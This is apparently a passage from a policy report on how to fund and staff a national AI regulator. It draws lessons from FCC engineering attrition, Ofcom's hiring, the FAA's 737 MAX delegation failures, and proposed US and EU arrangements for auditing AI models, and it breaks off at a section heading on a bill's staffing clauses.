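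A dispute can do similar damage. If B withholds its $25.2 million while a court considers the case, the regulator has $58.8 million left, enough for about 129 people. The law should therefore require developers to pay first and claim a refund later. Even then, a ruling against the method itself could force the regulator to repay all five developers at once.

A reserve would help, but adding 5% to every bill would raise only $4.2 million a year, so it would take eight years to cover the loss of A. The legislature would have to provide most of the reserve at the start, along with the money for the first year, when the regulator has no staff to calculate bills. It should also restrict what the reserve can be spent on. The CFPB's director used a large reserve as a reason to stop requesting money, and the House then tried to transfer most of it to the Treasury.

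Companies would also argue about what counts as revenue. A firm that sells access to its model can report a clear figure, but a firm that builds the model into a search engine or office software cannot easily separate the model's revenue from the rest of the product's. A fee for each model tested would avoid this question and match the regulator's costs more closely. But it would give developers a reason to call a new model an update, so the regulator would need its own definition of a new model.

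Foreign developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download are even harder to charge. They may have no office or revenue in the country, yet the regulator may need to test their models. The five paying firms would then be paying to test their competitors' products, and they could fairly ask the public to fund that testing.

### Dependence on the firms that pay

The main objection to fees is that a regulator may go easy on the firms that fund it. In a well-known US example from before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders could switch federal supervisors by changing their legal form, and the supervisors relied on fees from the institutions they oversaw. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings institutions. The office's largest fee payer was Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the biggest bank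 failure in US history. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

The lenders had power because they could take their fees elsewhere. Firms that cannot choose another supervisor have less power over the one they have. An AI developer that sells in a country would usually have only one national AI regulator there, but it could threaten to leave the market or withhold its newest model. In the example, A pays 40% of the budget, so its threat would worry every employee whose post depends on the fee. Fees suit an industry with so few developers less well than they suit banking, where hundreds of firms may share the cost.

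Several rules can reduce the danger. The law can set the formula so that the regulator never negotiates a fee with a firm it is investigating, and the tax authority can collect the money. A developer should owe the fee for the whole year even if it leaves halfway through, which gives the regulator time to adjust. Fines should go to the treasury. If the regulator kept them, it would have a financial reason to find violations, and firms would use that against it in court.

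Firms that pay for supervision also have a legitimate interest in knowing whether it is efficient. The regulator would meet that interest by publishing its costs and having them audited. A formal industry vote on the budget would go too far, because firms could use it to remove the posts they find most inconvenient. A small regulator may have only two or three people who can test a safeguard properly, and cutting their posts would look like a minor saving.

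Firms can also influence a publicly funded regulator by lobbying the legislators who vote on its budget. Combining public money with fees limits the damage that either legislators or developers can do. If the legislature paid $26 million a year, the institute's figure for a limited CAISI, and fees covered the remaining $58 million, the regulator could keep about 57 people even if no developer paid. If only A failed to pay its share, the regulator would have about $61 million and could keep 133. The law should guarantee a minimum public share for several years, because otherwise budget legislators will be tempted to replace public money with higher fees.

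## Keeping engineers after the founding years: the record of telecom regulators

A regulator with secure funding can still lose its specialists if it doesn't replace those who retire. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), founded in 1934, licenses radio and television stations and regulates telephone networks. Fees on the industry now pay for its ordinary budget, but it has far fewer engineers than it once did. Ofcom, its much younger British equivalent, has added technical staff in recent years.

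### Counting the FCC's engineers

In its annual report for 1948, the FCC listed 734 of its 1,380 employees in the Engineering Bureau and 105 in the Law Bureau (FCC 1948). Later counts of engineers come from GAO's *FCC Management* (2009).

| Year | Engineers | All staff | Engineers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | at most 734 | 1,380 | at most 53% |
| 2003 | 310 | 2,019 | 15% |
| 2006 | 268 | 1,821 | 15% |
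| 2008 | 280 | 1,800 | 16% |
| 2025 | not given | 1,433 | – |
| 2027 (requested) | not given | 1,294 | – |

The 1948 figure is an upper limit because it includes everyone in the bureau. A group of broadcast engineers told Radio World that the FCC had 720 engineers that year, but that would leave almost no clerks or technicians in a bureau that ran 33 field offices. Even if only half the bureau were engineers, they would have made up 27% of the FCC's staff, well above the later share.

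Most of the fall in engineers' share of FCC staff happened before 2003. Between 2003 and 2008, the number of engineers fell by 10% and total staff fell by 11%, so the share barely changed. Total staff has kept falling. It was 2,112 full-time equivalents in 1995, according to an FCC staffing history, and the 2027 budget request would take it below its 1948 level. If engineers still make up about 15% of staff, that request would leave roughly 200 of them. A legislator could not check the number of engineers from the request, because it counts staff by office and not by profession.

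### Why the number fell

Some of the work that FCC engineers once did has moved outside the agency. In 1948 the field staff made nearly 30,000 inspections, gave almost 100,000 examinations to radio operators and shut down 153 illegal stations. Congress later let volunteers run the examinations for amateur radio licences and let outside bodies inspect ships' radios. The agency needs fewer engineers when others do this work, so not all of the decline in their number should count as lost capacity.

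Auctions of radio frequencies, merger reviews and a 1996 law meant to increase competition between telecom companies created more work for the FCC's lawyers and economists. In 2025 the agency's economics office had 103 full-time-equivalent staff and its engineering office had 74, although other engineers work in the bureaus that regulate each industry.

The FCC also stopped replacing the engineers it still needed. Michael Marcus, a former FCC engineer, wrote on his blog SpectrumTalk (2006) that chairmen had responded to two decades of budget trouble by keeping existing staff and cutting hiring and training. According to an account published by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, outside hiring fell to almost nothing in the 1980s. The FCC also refused to pay for field employees to move to Washington, which ended a traditional source of experienced staff for headquarters. These are insiders'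 recollections, but they are consistent with the ages of the staff. When Michael Powell became chairman in 2001, 30% to 45% of the engineers were nearing retirement age, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC needs more engineers*.

GAO's *Organizing the Federal Communications Commission for Greater Management and Regulatory Effectiveness* (1979) gave Congress an early warning that the FCC had no plan for its future workforce and had long used its engineers and lawyers poorly. One official told the auditors that planning more than two years ahead was "a waste of effort" for such a small agency. Planning would not have solved everything, because the White House budget office also limited new posts. For fiscal 1980, the FCC's offices asked for 493, the commission requested 118, and the budget office approved five.

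By 2009 the FCC was hiring engineers again, but it was losing experienced ones faster than it could replace them. It hired 53 engineers in fiscal 2007 and 2008, 43 of them at entry level, while 30 retired. It expected 45% of its supervising engineers to be eligible to retire by 2011. GAO blamed uncompetitive pay and late budgets for some of the FCC's difficulty recruiting. For at least four years in a row, the office that employed most of the FCC's economists had received its hiring money too late for the profession's main recruitment meeting.

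A hiring freeze harms an agency slowly if its staff tend to stay for decades. If a regulator with 100 specialists stops hiring and 5% leave each year, it will have about 60 left after ten years. At 15% a year, the rate at the SEC in fiscal 2000, it will have about 61 left after only three. An AI regulator's staff will probably be younger than the FCC's and have better offers elsewhere, so it could lose as much in a freeze of a few years as the FCC lost in a decade.

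### Closed offices and unfilled posts

The FCC's field offices find the source of interference, which occurs when one radio signal disrupts another. DIYmedia's *Now They Tell Us* reported that the FCC had closed 11 field offices within several months, leaving 14 offices and 34 field agents for the whole country. In 1948 the FCC had 473 field employees, though they did many tasks that have since disappeared.

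The FCC also abolished the engineering division of its Media Bureau, which licenses broadcasters, and moved the staff into a division that analyses the industry. The FCC said this would bring technical expertise closer to policy work and individual cases, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Folds Media Bureau's Engineering Division into the Industry Analysis Division*. It may well have done so, but engineers who report to a manager from another profession can end up spending their time on general work, a change that headcount figures will not reflect.

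The most recent losses came in 2025. The FCC's full-time staff fell from 1,461 at the start of that fiscal year to 1,383 by late April, after early retirements, a federal resignation scheme and ordinary turnover, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Touts Job Cuts, Savings Ahead of Congressional Hearing*. Communications Daily's *FCC Hit by Wave of Retirements Some Raise Brain Drain Concerns* (2025) reported that industry officials had feared engineers would leave.

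The FCC does not plan to replace departing staff in 2027, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Plans Leaner Staff, Possible FM Auctions in Budget Request*. The engineering office would have 66 people, 11% fewer than in 2025. The general counsel's office would shrink by 18% over the same period, so the FCC is not singling out engineers. But an agency that leaves every vacancy open does not choose which skills it loses, because that depends on which specialists retire or get a better offer.

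### Whether the losses did harm

GAO was unsure how much the losses had affected the FCC's work. In a 2008 survey, 75% of FCC staff said the workforce had the skills it needed, about the same as in the rest of the government. The FCC's managing director accepted that expertise was critical but disputed GAO's conclusion that retirements were eroding it, according to Government Executive's *Report says size of FCC staff decreased steadily during past decade* (2010). *Kudos to the FCC for adding engineering muscle*, a column in Urgent Communications, called the usual complaint about too many lawyers a bit harsh and blamed the FCC's troubles on its having too many duties.

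The FCC showed some signs of strain. As the bureaus lost experienced engineers, they passed more of their complex work to the central engineering office, and an official told GAO that more engineers would speed up analysis. In 2014 the chairman, Tom Wheeler, told Congress that the FCC could use more engineers (Stimson 2014, *Wheeler Says FCC Needs More Engineers*). Agency heads usually want more staff, so the FCC's handling of disputed engineering evidence is a better test of its technical capacity.

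In January 2000, the FCC authorized low-power FM stations, which are small community broadcasters. Established broadcasters submitted receiver tests and argued that the new stations would drown out existing ones three channels away on the dial. The FCC's engineers ran their own tests and concluded that the risk was small. Congress sided with the broadcasters that December, requiring wider spacing between the new stations and existing ones and ordering an outside study. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, reported in 2003 that the extra spacing was mostly unnecessary, and Congress removed the requirement in a law signed in January 2011. The FCC had enough technical capacity to reach a sound conclusion, but Congress took a decade to write that conclusion into law.

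In 2020 the FCC let 5G mobile networks use frequencies close to those used by radar altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground. An aviation research institute filed tests in which some altimeters suffered interference, and T-Mobile filed a critique of those tests. The FCC concluded that the tests did not show that harmful interference was likely, and that a 220-megahertz gap between the two uses would be enough. It relied on the studies the two sides had filed and did not test the altimeters itself. In late 2021 the aviation regulator restricted some landings in bad weather. The mobile companies twice postponed their launch and then limited their signals near airports while airlines fitted filters.

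In the altimeter dispute, the FCC had no measurements of its own to offer when the aviation regulator disagreed. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if a developer's tests indicated that a model was safe, an outside group's tests indicated the opposite, and its own staff had run no tests. The FCC may still have been right, since the restrictions were precautionary and mobile networks elsewhere already used nearby frequencies, and no one can show that 50 more engineers would have changed the decision.

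### What the laboratory can check

In 1948 the FCC's laboratory tested new equipment before manufacturers could sell it. This let it fix interference from medical and industrial heating equipment before the machines became widespread. Field staff had to trace other sources of interference, including drawbridges and miniature aquariums, after the problems appeared.

Private laboratories now test most devices, and private bodies certify them under FCC rules. The FCC's own laboratory sets test methods, handles unfamiliar technology and checks some products already on sale. It can measure how strongly a device transmits and on which frequencies, and can check a company's figures, but it cannot easily establish how millions of older receivers, or every altimeter model in service, will react to a new service on nearby frequencies. To find out, it needs equipment and data from the companies that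 make or use the receivers and altimeters, which may be parties to the dispute.

The laboratory also depends on whom the FCC can hire. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) announced a new head for it, whose most recent job was running systems behind Verizon's 5G network. GAO's interviewees had asked for this kind of industry experience, but the office also has to judge Verizon's technical claims. Pay remains a constraint for engineers below that level. An advert, FCC's *Electronics Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026), offered from $169,279 up to the general federal pay cap for a top-grade post. It listed the job as open to current agency employees, so filling it may keep an engineer from leaving but would not add one to the staff.

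### An engineer for each commissioner

In 1952 Congress amended the law to let each FCC commissioner appoint an engineering assistant, a legal assistant and a secretary. In 1982 it let each commissioner appoint three professional assistants of any kind instead, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *FCC Commissioners' Technical Resource Enhancement Act* (2010). James Quello, then a commissioner, had argued that the law should limit the number of assistants and let commissioners choose their professions.

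His argument is reasonable for a body whose work changes, but it leaves every commissioner free to hire only lawyers. The Senate committee's 2010 bill would have let each commissioner hire an electrical engineer or computer scientist in addition to the existing assistants, for about $1 million a year in total. Its sponsors tried again with the U.S. Senate's *FCC Technical Expertise Capacity Heightening Act* (2011), but neither bill became law.

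These posts would have let commissioners question the analysis they received, though they would have added little to the FCC's ability to run tests. GAO found that some chairmen had restricted the other commissioners' access to staff analyses, and a commissioner with their own engineer depends less on the chairman's goodwill. For an AI regulator with a multi-member board, a clause adding one technical adviser per member costs little and avoids Quello's objection because it takes away no existing post.

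### Ofcom's different start

The British Parliament created Ofcom in 2002 and gave it most of its powers in 2003. Ofcom replaced five bodies at the end of 2003: the separate regulators for telecoms, commercial television and commercial radio, the Broadcasting Standards Commission, and the Radiocommunications Agency, which managed radio frequencies. Ofcom inherited engineers, field staff and a monitoring station from the agency, so it did not have to build a technical team from nothing.

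Ofcom is a public corporation and its employees are not civil servants, so it can set their pay outside the civil service scales. It funds much of its work by charging broadcasters, telecom companies and, since 2011, postal operators, and it keeps part of the licence fees that users of radio frequencies pay. But the government still caps its spending, which limits how far it can use its freedom over pay.

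Ofcom's largest new task came with the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires online services to reduce illegal content and protect children. The government had chosen Ofcom as the regulator years earlier, so Ofcom could recruit while Parliament was still debating the bill. It had nearly 350 people working on online safety when the act passed, including recruits from Meta, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 Ofcom said it had more than 100 technology experts, about 60 of them specialists in AI. It paid for the preparations from licence income, and the act lets it recover the cost from large online companies.

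Most of the 350 were not engineers. The 60 AI specialists are a better measure of technical capacity, but they also support Ofcom's other work. Checking how a platform recommends videos is also different from testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The figures leave out the radio engineers that Ofcom inherited, so they do not show whether it replaced those who retired.

### What explains the difference

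| | FCC | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Federal commission, created in 1934 | Public corporation, created in 2002 |
| Pay | General federal scale, with a cap | Sets its own pay within a spending ceiling |
| Funding | Fees, up to a limit Congress sets each year | Fees and licence income, up to a limit the government sets |
| Added duties | Competition, auctions, broadband | Post, the BBC, online safety |
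| Recent technical staffing | Engineering office shrinking | AI and data team growing |

Fees probably don't explain the contrast, because both regulators depend on them and need the government's permission to spend more. The FCC's frequency auctions have raised more than $233 billion for the government, yet the agency plans to shrink.

The effects of pay and new duties are harder to separate. Ofcom could set its own pay from the start, but it built most of its AI team after the government gave it a new task and the money to prepare for it, so freedom over pay was not enough on its own. The FCC also grew quickly when Congress ordered a national broadband plan in 2009, using faster hiring procedures, temporary consultants and staff from other agencies. This suggests that a funded new duty can bring in specialists even under a pay cap, although temporary staff do not rebuild a permanent team.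 Comparing two regulators in different labour markets cannot show how much Ofcom's pay helps it keep the people it recruited.

### Warning signs a legislature can track

The decline in the FCC's technical capacity was visible years before anyone could identify a decision it had made worse. A founding statute could require an AI regulator to report the same signs of decline.

| Warning sign | At the FCC | What the regulator would report |
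|---|---|---|
| An ageing or departing workforce | 45% of supervising engineers able to retire by 2011 | Share of each specialty able to retire, or with a contract ending, within three years |
| Vacancies held open | No plan to refill posts in 2027 | Every technical post empty for over 90 days, and who decided to leave it empty |
| Specialists moved to general work | Media engineers merged into an industry analysis division | Share of technical staff's time spent on testing and analysis |
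| Closed laboratories and offices | 11 field offices closed within months | Tests run each year, and what each closed site used to do |
| Reliance on firms' filings | Altimeter decision based on filed studies | Number of disputed technical findings, and how many staff reproduced |

Congress has required something similar before. Amendments in 1952 required the FCC to give Congress material each year for judging "the adequacy of its staff and equipment" (FCC, *22d annual report*, 1956). The agency also had to report who joined and who left, but by 1959 it was putting those details in an unprinted supplement (FCC, 1959). A year later Congress dropped the requirement to include certain employee data (FCC, 1960). A one-page table of specialties, vacancies and tests would be harder to drop unnoticed than a list of names and biographies, which is easy to dismiss as paperwork.

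GAO wanted the FCC to go further and set targets for the expertise it needed. FCC officials replied that needs changed quickly and that two departures could leave a gap in a fully staffed team. This objection is even stronger for an AI regulator, because the useful skills may change within a year. Such a regulator could instead report how many essential tasks only one employee can do. That number stays meaningful as the tasks change, and it shows a small team's weakness before the last person who can do a task leaves.

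Legislatures can also specify in statute when a decline in the number of engineers requires a response, such as a recovery plan sent to the budget committee. The FCC lost 3% of its engineers in fiscal 2004, 5% in 2005 and 6% in 2006, so a rule triggered by a 10% fall in one year would not have applied in any of those years, even though the agency lost 14% over the three years. The law should compare each year's number with the number three years earlier and with the regulator's highest ever.

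## Relying on outside experts and company testing

Private laboratories test most radio devices under the FCC's rules, so the FCC needs only a small laboratory of its own. An AI regulator could similarly use outside experts to reduce the number of permanent staff it needs. Much would then depend on who pays those experts, who sees the raw evidence and who can overrule their result. In a model evaluation, the raw evidence is the full record of what the testers asked, which tools they let the model use and what the model did.

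| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the raw evidence | Who can overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The regulator, the home employer or both | The secondee and the regulator's staff | The regulator's managers |
| Advisory panel | Usually the regulator, by the day | The regulator; members see what it shares | The regulator, which can ignore the advice |
| Laboratory contract | The regulator | The laboratory, and the regulator if the contract says so | The regulator, if it can tell that the test was poor |
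| Licensed auditor | The firm | The auditor, and the regulator if the law says so | The licensing body, mostly by withdrawing the licence |
| The firm's own staff | The firm | The firm | The regulator, if it looks |

A secondee is an employee whom a university, a company or another public body lends for a fixed period. US agencies can borrow people from universities and some non-profits for two years, and extend the loan for two more. Secondees see everything their temporary colleagues see and take what they learn back to their employer, which is a serious problem if that employer is an AI developer.

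Laboratory contracts suit fields in which a regulator could not hire its own experts. Hardly any regulator could recruit nuclear weapons designers, for example, but a national laboratory already has them. The contract should give the regulator the full test records and the right to reuse the test, because otherwise the regulator is paying for a report it cannot check.

In delegated assessment, a firm's own staff or licensed outside auditors do the technical checking, and the regulator reviews their work. The best-documented failure of this arrangement occurred in aviation.

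### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has delegated part of that work to manufacturers for decades. A large manufacturer sets up a unit of its own engineers, who check designs against FAA rules and sign approvals on the agency's behalf. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and which its own engineers will make. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

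The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia before the aircraft crashed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A similar crash in Ethiopia in March 2019 brought the total deaths to 346.

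Congress had widened delegation 24 days before the first MAX crash. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 told the agency to "delegate fully" every function in a manufacturer's approved procedures manual, unless a later inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit, so the FAA now had to justify taking work back. The law cannot have caused the MAX failure, because the FAA had certified the aircraft 19 months earlier. But legislators were relying on an excellent safety record, with one US airline passenger death in more than ten years. When accidents are that rare, a good record is weak evidence that delegation works, and the defective aircraft was already carrying passengers when the law passed.

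The FAA then asked specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and could not independently assess Boeing's work on it. Boeing had first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The certification documents were not adequately updated to reflect the change and contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function. Information about MCAS was scattered through them, so readers would have had to piece together how the system worked.

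The review also found too few specialists. Some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited knowledge of important technical aspects of the aircraft, and the agency had very few experts on how pilots interact with automated systems. The office delegated a high percentage of the findings to Boeing's unit, but it had to make the rest itself while supervising that unit. The reviewers said extensive delegation does not itself compromise safety if the agency stays properly engaged.

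### Staffing, incentives and concealment

The reviewers said only that the shortage of staff "may have contributed" to the FAA's limited involvement, and other evidence supports this caution. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the more aggressive version of MCAS, but key certification engineers said they did not. A larger workforce with the same poor communication could have made the same mistake.

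Boeing also withheld information about MCAS. It removed the system from the draft pilots' manual, which left the FAA board that judged training needs without a full understanding of it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived that board about the change to MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the international reviewers also concluded that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately.

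The House committee's investigators treated incentives as the main problem. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists their five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. The list does not include a shortage of FAA engineers. Representation was conflicted because Boeing paid the people who acted for the FAA, and the international reviewers heard reports of undue pressure on them. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report while investigating misconduct, so they had more reason to look for misconduct than for staff shortages. But their account of the incentives fits what happened after the first crash. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The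 agency had the skill to make that estimate but still left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software.

Staffing best explains why the FAA failed to discover the problem with MCAS before certification. The agency had to discover it because of Boeing's incentives and concealment. An honest and complete account of the system would have left the FAA much less to investigate. More engineers would probably have improved the chance that somebody asked what had changed, but they would not have altered senior officials' decision in December 2018 to let the plane keep flying.

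Congress addressed all of these causes in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose the details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, or face civil penalties. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related findings. It also approves each member of the manufacturer's unit, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with their work. The act authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists.

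The new rules on interference did not remove the conflict of interest, because engineers still know that their managers decide their raises. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

Advisory panels also had a part in the MAX's return to service. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how outside specialists and FAA staff examined the redesigned MCAS, ran trials in Boeing's engineering simulator, and found the system safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA completed a list of actions. The international reviewers had earlier been unable to judge whether the design suited maintenance because nobody on their team knew enough about the subject. A panel can find errors that the agency missed, but it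 depends on the firm's equipment and its own members' expertise.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers. The alert is a useful safeguard against a regulator that is reluctant to investigate, and the FAA had no similar mechanism.

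Panel members cannot require a developer to give them evidence. They can ask the Commission to request information from the developer, but the Commission may refuse, so an alert will often be based on published material or on what members find by using the product. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would give them much better access.

The panel's sixty members may provide less capacity than their number suggests, because they have other jobs. If each gave the panel 20 days a year, they would supply 1,200 days, or about 5.5 full-time equivalents. That is enough to advise on difficult cases in many specialties, but not to replace an evaluation team. The Office also needs someone who can turn a vague worry into a precise question for the panel and judge the answer.

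### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act draft

In the United States, two members of the House have proposed a system of licensed auditors. They released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) as a discussion draft in June, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. CAISI's director would write the licensing rules and issue the licences.

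Developers would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to their systems and staff, and the auditor would have to report any important limit on what it could see. It would send its report directly to CAISI's director, who could also demand the supporting materials. The auditor would have to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and whether the developer follows its own published framework. Judging adequacy guards against relying on compliance alone, a mistake in the MAX case, where Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

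The provisions for checking the auditor's work are weaker. If the director wants to "reproduce or validate" a finding, the draft lets CAISI order the developer to obtain another audit. The developer would again choose and pay the auditor, and the draft does not require a different one. CAISI may run its own evaluations, but it cannot compel a developer to provide a model for them under the draft. The director could therefore read everything the auditor collected but be unable to repeat the test.

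Under the draft, a developer that ignored its auditor's advice would not automatically be in breach. A duty to follow the advice would have to come from regulations the director writes later. The developer must still tell the director what it has done in response to the advice, and the draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to report, refusing access or making false statements.

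Licensed auditors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small auditors might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes a strong reason to be careful. The threat of losing a licence has to take the place of lawsuits, and CAISI can make that threat only if its staff can recognize a bad audit.

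The timetable would strain a new staff. The draft allows 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint a director, while developers must have a licensed auditor within a year of enactment. If officials used all of that time, the director would have about seven months to write the rules, consult on them and license the first auditors. The audit provisions expire three years after enactment, so a firm that invested in testing staff could count on only about two years of audit work.

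### Auditors that the companies hire

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed, without any law requiring it, to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The promise carries out an accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks it, the external auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

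Under the AI labs' pledges to hire auditors, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its findings. No public body has a right to see the evidence or overrule the conclusion. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standard to apply.

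The accord is still more specific than the pledges AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The companies promised outside testing but, as O'Brien and Miller reported, did not specify who would do it. Board members who receive a critical audit also can't claim that nobody told them about the problems. A legislature could build on this cheaply by requiring the companies to send the same reports, with the supporting records, to a regulator.

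### The case for outsiders

The best argument for using outside evaluators is that there are too few good evaluators for every government to employ a full team. A private auditor can pay more than public pay scales allow, and one group of biology specialists can test models for several countries. Outsiders can also start sooner. Applicants to the EU AI Office's 2026 recruitment call could wait more than a year, while an existing laboratory can begin once it signs a contract.

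The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US agencies, so accredited private auditors under public oversight should make more of the technical judgements. This would make it harder for a new administration to remove all the testers at once, though the administration could still change who accredits them.

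Competition between evaluators can lower prices and catch errors. If two auditors each miss a dangerous capability 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it in only 9% of cases. If they use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure rises towards 30%. Competition for clients can also weaken audits, because a developer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to prefer the one that finds less. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that a clearinghouse assign auditors instead. However, its proposed industry fee is opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could decline to take part.

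Even if these arguments are right, a regulator still needs staff who can judge an auditor's work. Without them, it would have to choose between two conflicting audits by the auditors' reputations or the quality of the writing.

### A minimum core

A function is safe to buy in if the regulator's own employees would notice when the contractor did it badly. Applied to the main tasks of an AI regulator, this rule gives the following division:

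| Function | Safe to buy in? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building test tasks and simulated networks | Yes | Staff can run them and see whether they work |
| Grading answers in rare fields, such as nuclear weapons | Yes, from a public laboratory | The regulator could not employ enough experts |
| Running routine tests | Yes | Staff can repeat a sample |
| Deciding what to test and which results are unacceptable | No | The choice determines what anyone can find |
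| Reading raw records for gaps | No | A contractor's summary may omit its own mistakes |
| Repeating a sample of tests | No | Otherwise nobody checks the auditors |
| Licensing and removing auditors | No | A contractor would be judging rivals or future clients |
| Defending a finding and acting on it | No | The developer's experts will challenge the regulator's staff |

FAA staff would have had a good chance of finding the danger in the 737 MAX if they had read the full records and repeated a sample of Boeing's simulator trials with ordinary airline pilots and a failed sensor. But they would have had to know that MCAS had changed, so this core of in-house staff also needs a law requiring firms to disclose changes. The core would not have helped in December 2018, when the FAA had an alarming estimate from its own staff and did not ground the aircraft. A duty to publish such estimates, or to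 send them to a legislative committee, would address that failure better than hiring more engineers.

The core can be small. Suppose six developers each have two audits a year, divided equally among three auditors, and the regulator repeats part of every fourth audit. An auditor who cuts corners every time would have a 68% chance of being caught within a year and 90% within two, provided that the repeat exposes the shortcut. The work might look like this:

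| Task | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|
| Reading 12 audits, at 4 weeks each | 48 |
| Repeating one risk test in 3 audits, at 8 weeks each | 24 |
| Licensing and supervising 3 auditors, at 10 weeks each | 30 |
| Keeping the regulator's own tests current for 3 risks, at 26 weeks each | 78 |
| Decisions, incidents and disputes | 44 |
| Total | 224 |

At 44 working weeks a year, this is about five full-time staff. The weeks are guesses, but doubling all of them gives only about ten. Covering the full range of skills takes more people. The core needs two people each for hacking, biology, chemistry, elicitation, safeguards and the security of the test computers, so that work in each area can continue if one person resigns. Those 12 technical staff would cost about $5.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress' average rate, and more if several of them are senior researchers.

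Twelve people could supervise a working market of auditors, but they could not do the auditors' work themselves if the auditors proved unreliable or a developer refused to hire one. A legislature that chooses a small staff should therefore give the regulator a right of access to the models and reserve funds to commission tests directly. The Great American AI Act draft would provide the licensing powers and the supporting records, but it would need an added clause letting CAISI's staff test a developer's model themselves.

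A small core of staff may also lose their skills if they only read other people's reports. The FAA's Boeing office had to split its time between making its own findings and supervising Boeing's unit, and a regulator under pressure will be tempted to drop the repeat tests first. The law can reserve a share of staff time for these tests. It can also adopt the standard that international reviewers proposed for the FAA, that a lack of experienced engineers should never decide whether the agency makes a finding itself or delegates it. The regulator would record each time it accepted outside work because none of its own staff was available, and report the number every year.

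## Reading a bill clause by clause: the US AI Security and Innovation Act

Legislators usually consider a regulator's mandate, pay, hiring and funding as clauses of one bill. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is a manageable example at 16 pages. It would give a statutory basis to CAISI, which the executive branch set up without one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with four original co-sponsors, including a Democrat and Brian Babin, the chairman of the House Science Committee (official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026).

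The committee approved an amended bill a week later. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) replaced the bill's entire text, and members then added three more duties. According to the committee's descriptions, those additions did not change the clauses on money, staff, pay, the director or the bill's expiry.

### Money

The substitute states that $20 million "is to be authorized to be appropriated" for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The usual wording is "is authorized", so the extra words look like a drafting error that should be corrected before a vote. Either way, the clause only authorizes the money. CAISI has received $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and Congress could keep appropriating that amount without breaching the new law.

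The sum also stays flat at $20 million for six years. That pays for about 44 people at the Institute for Progress' rates. If costs rose by 3% a year, it would pay for about 38 by 2032.

The bill's dates are also inconsistent, because it authorizes money for six fiscal years but all its provisions expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the centre's legal basis would end three months into fiscal 2032, and most of that year's $20 million would have no purpose.

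### Fifteen experts and their pay
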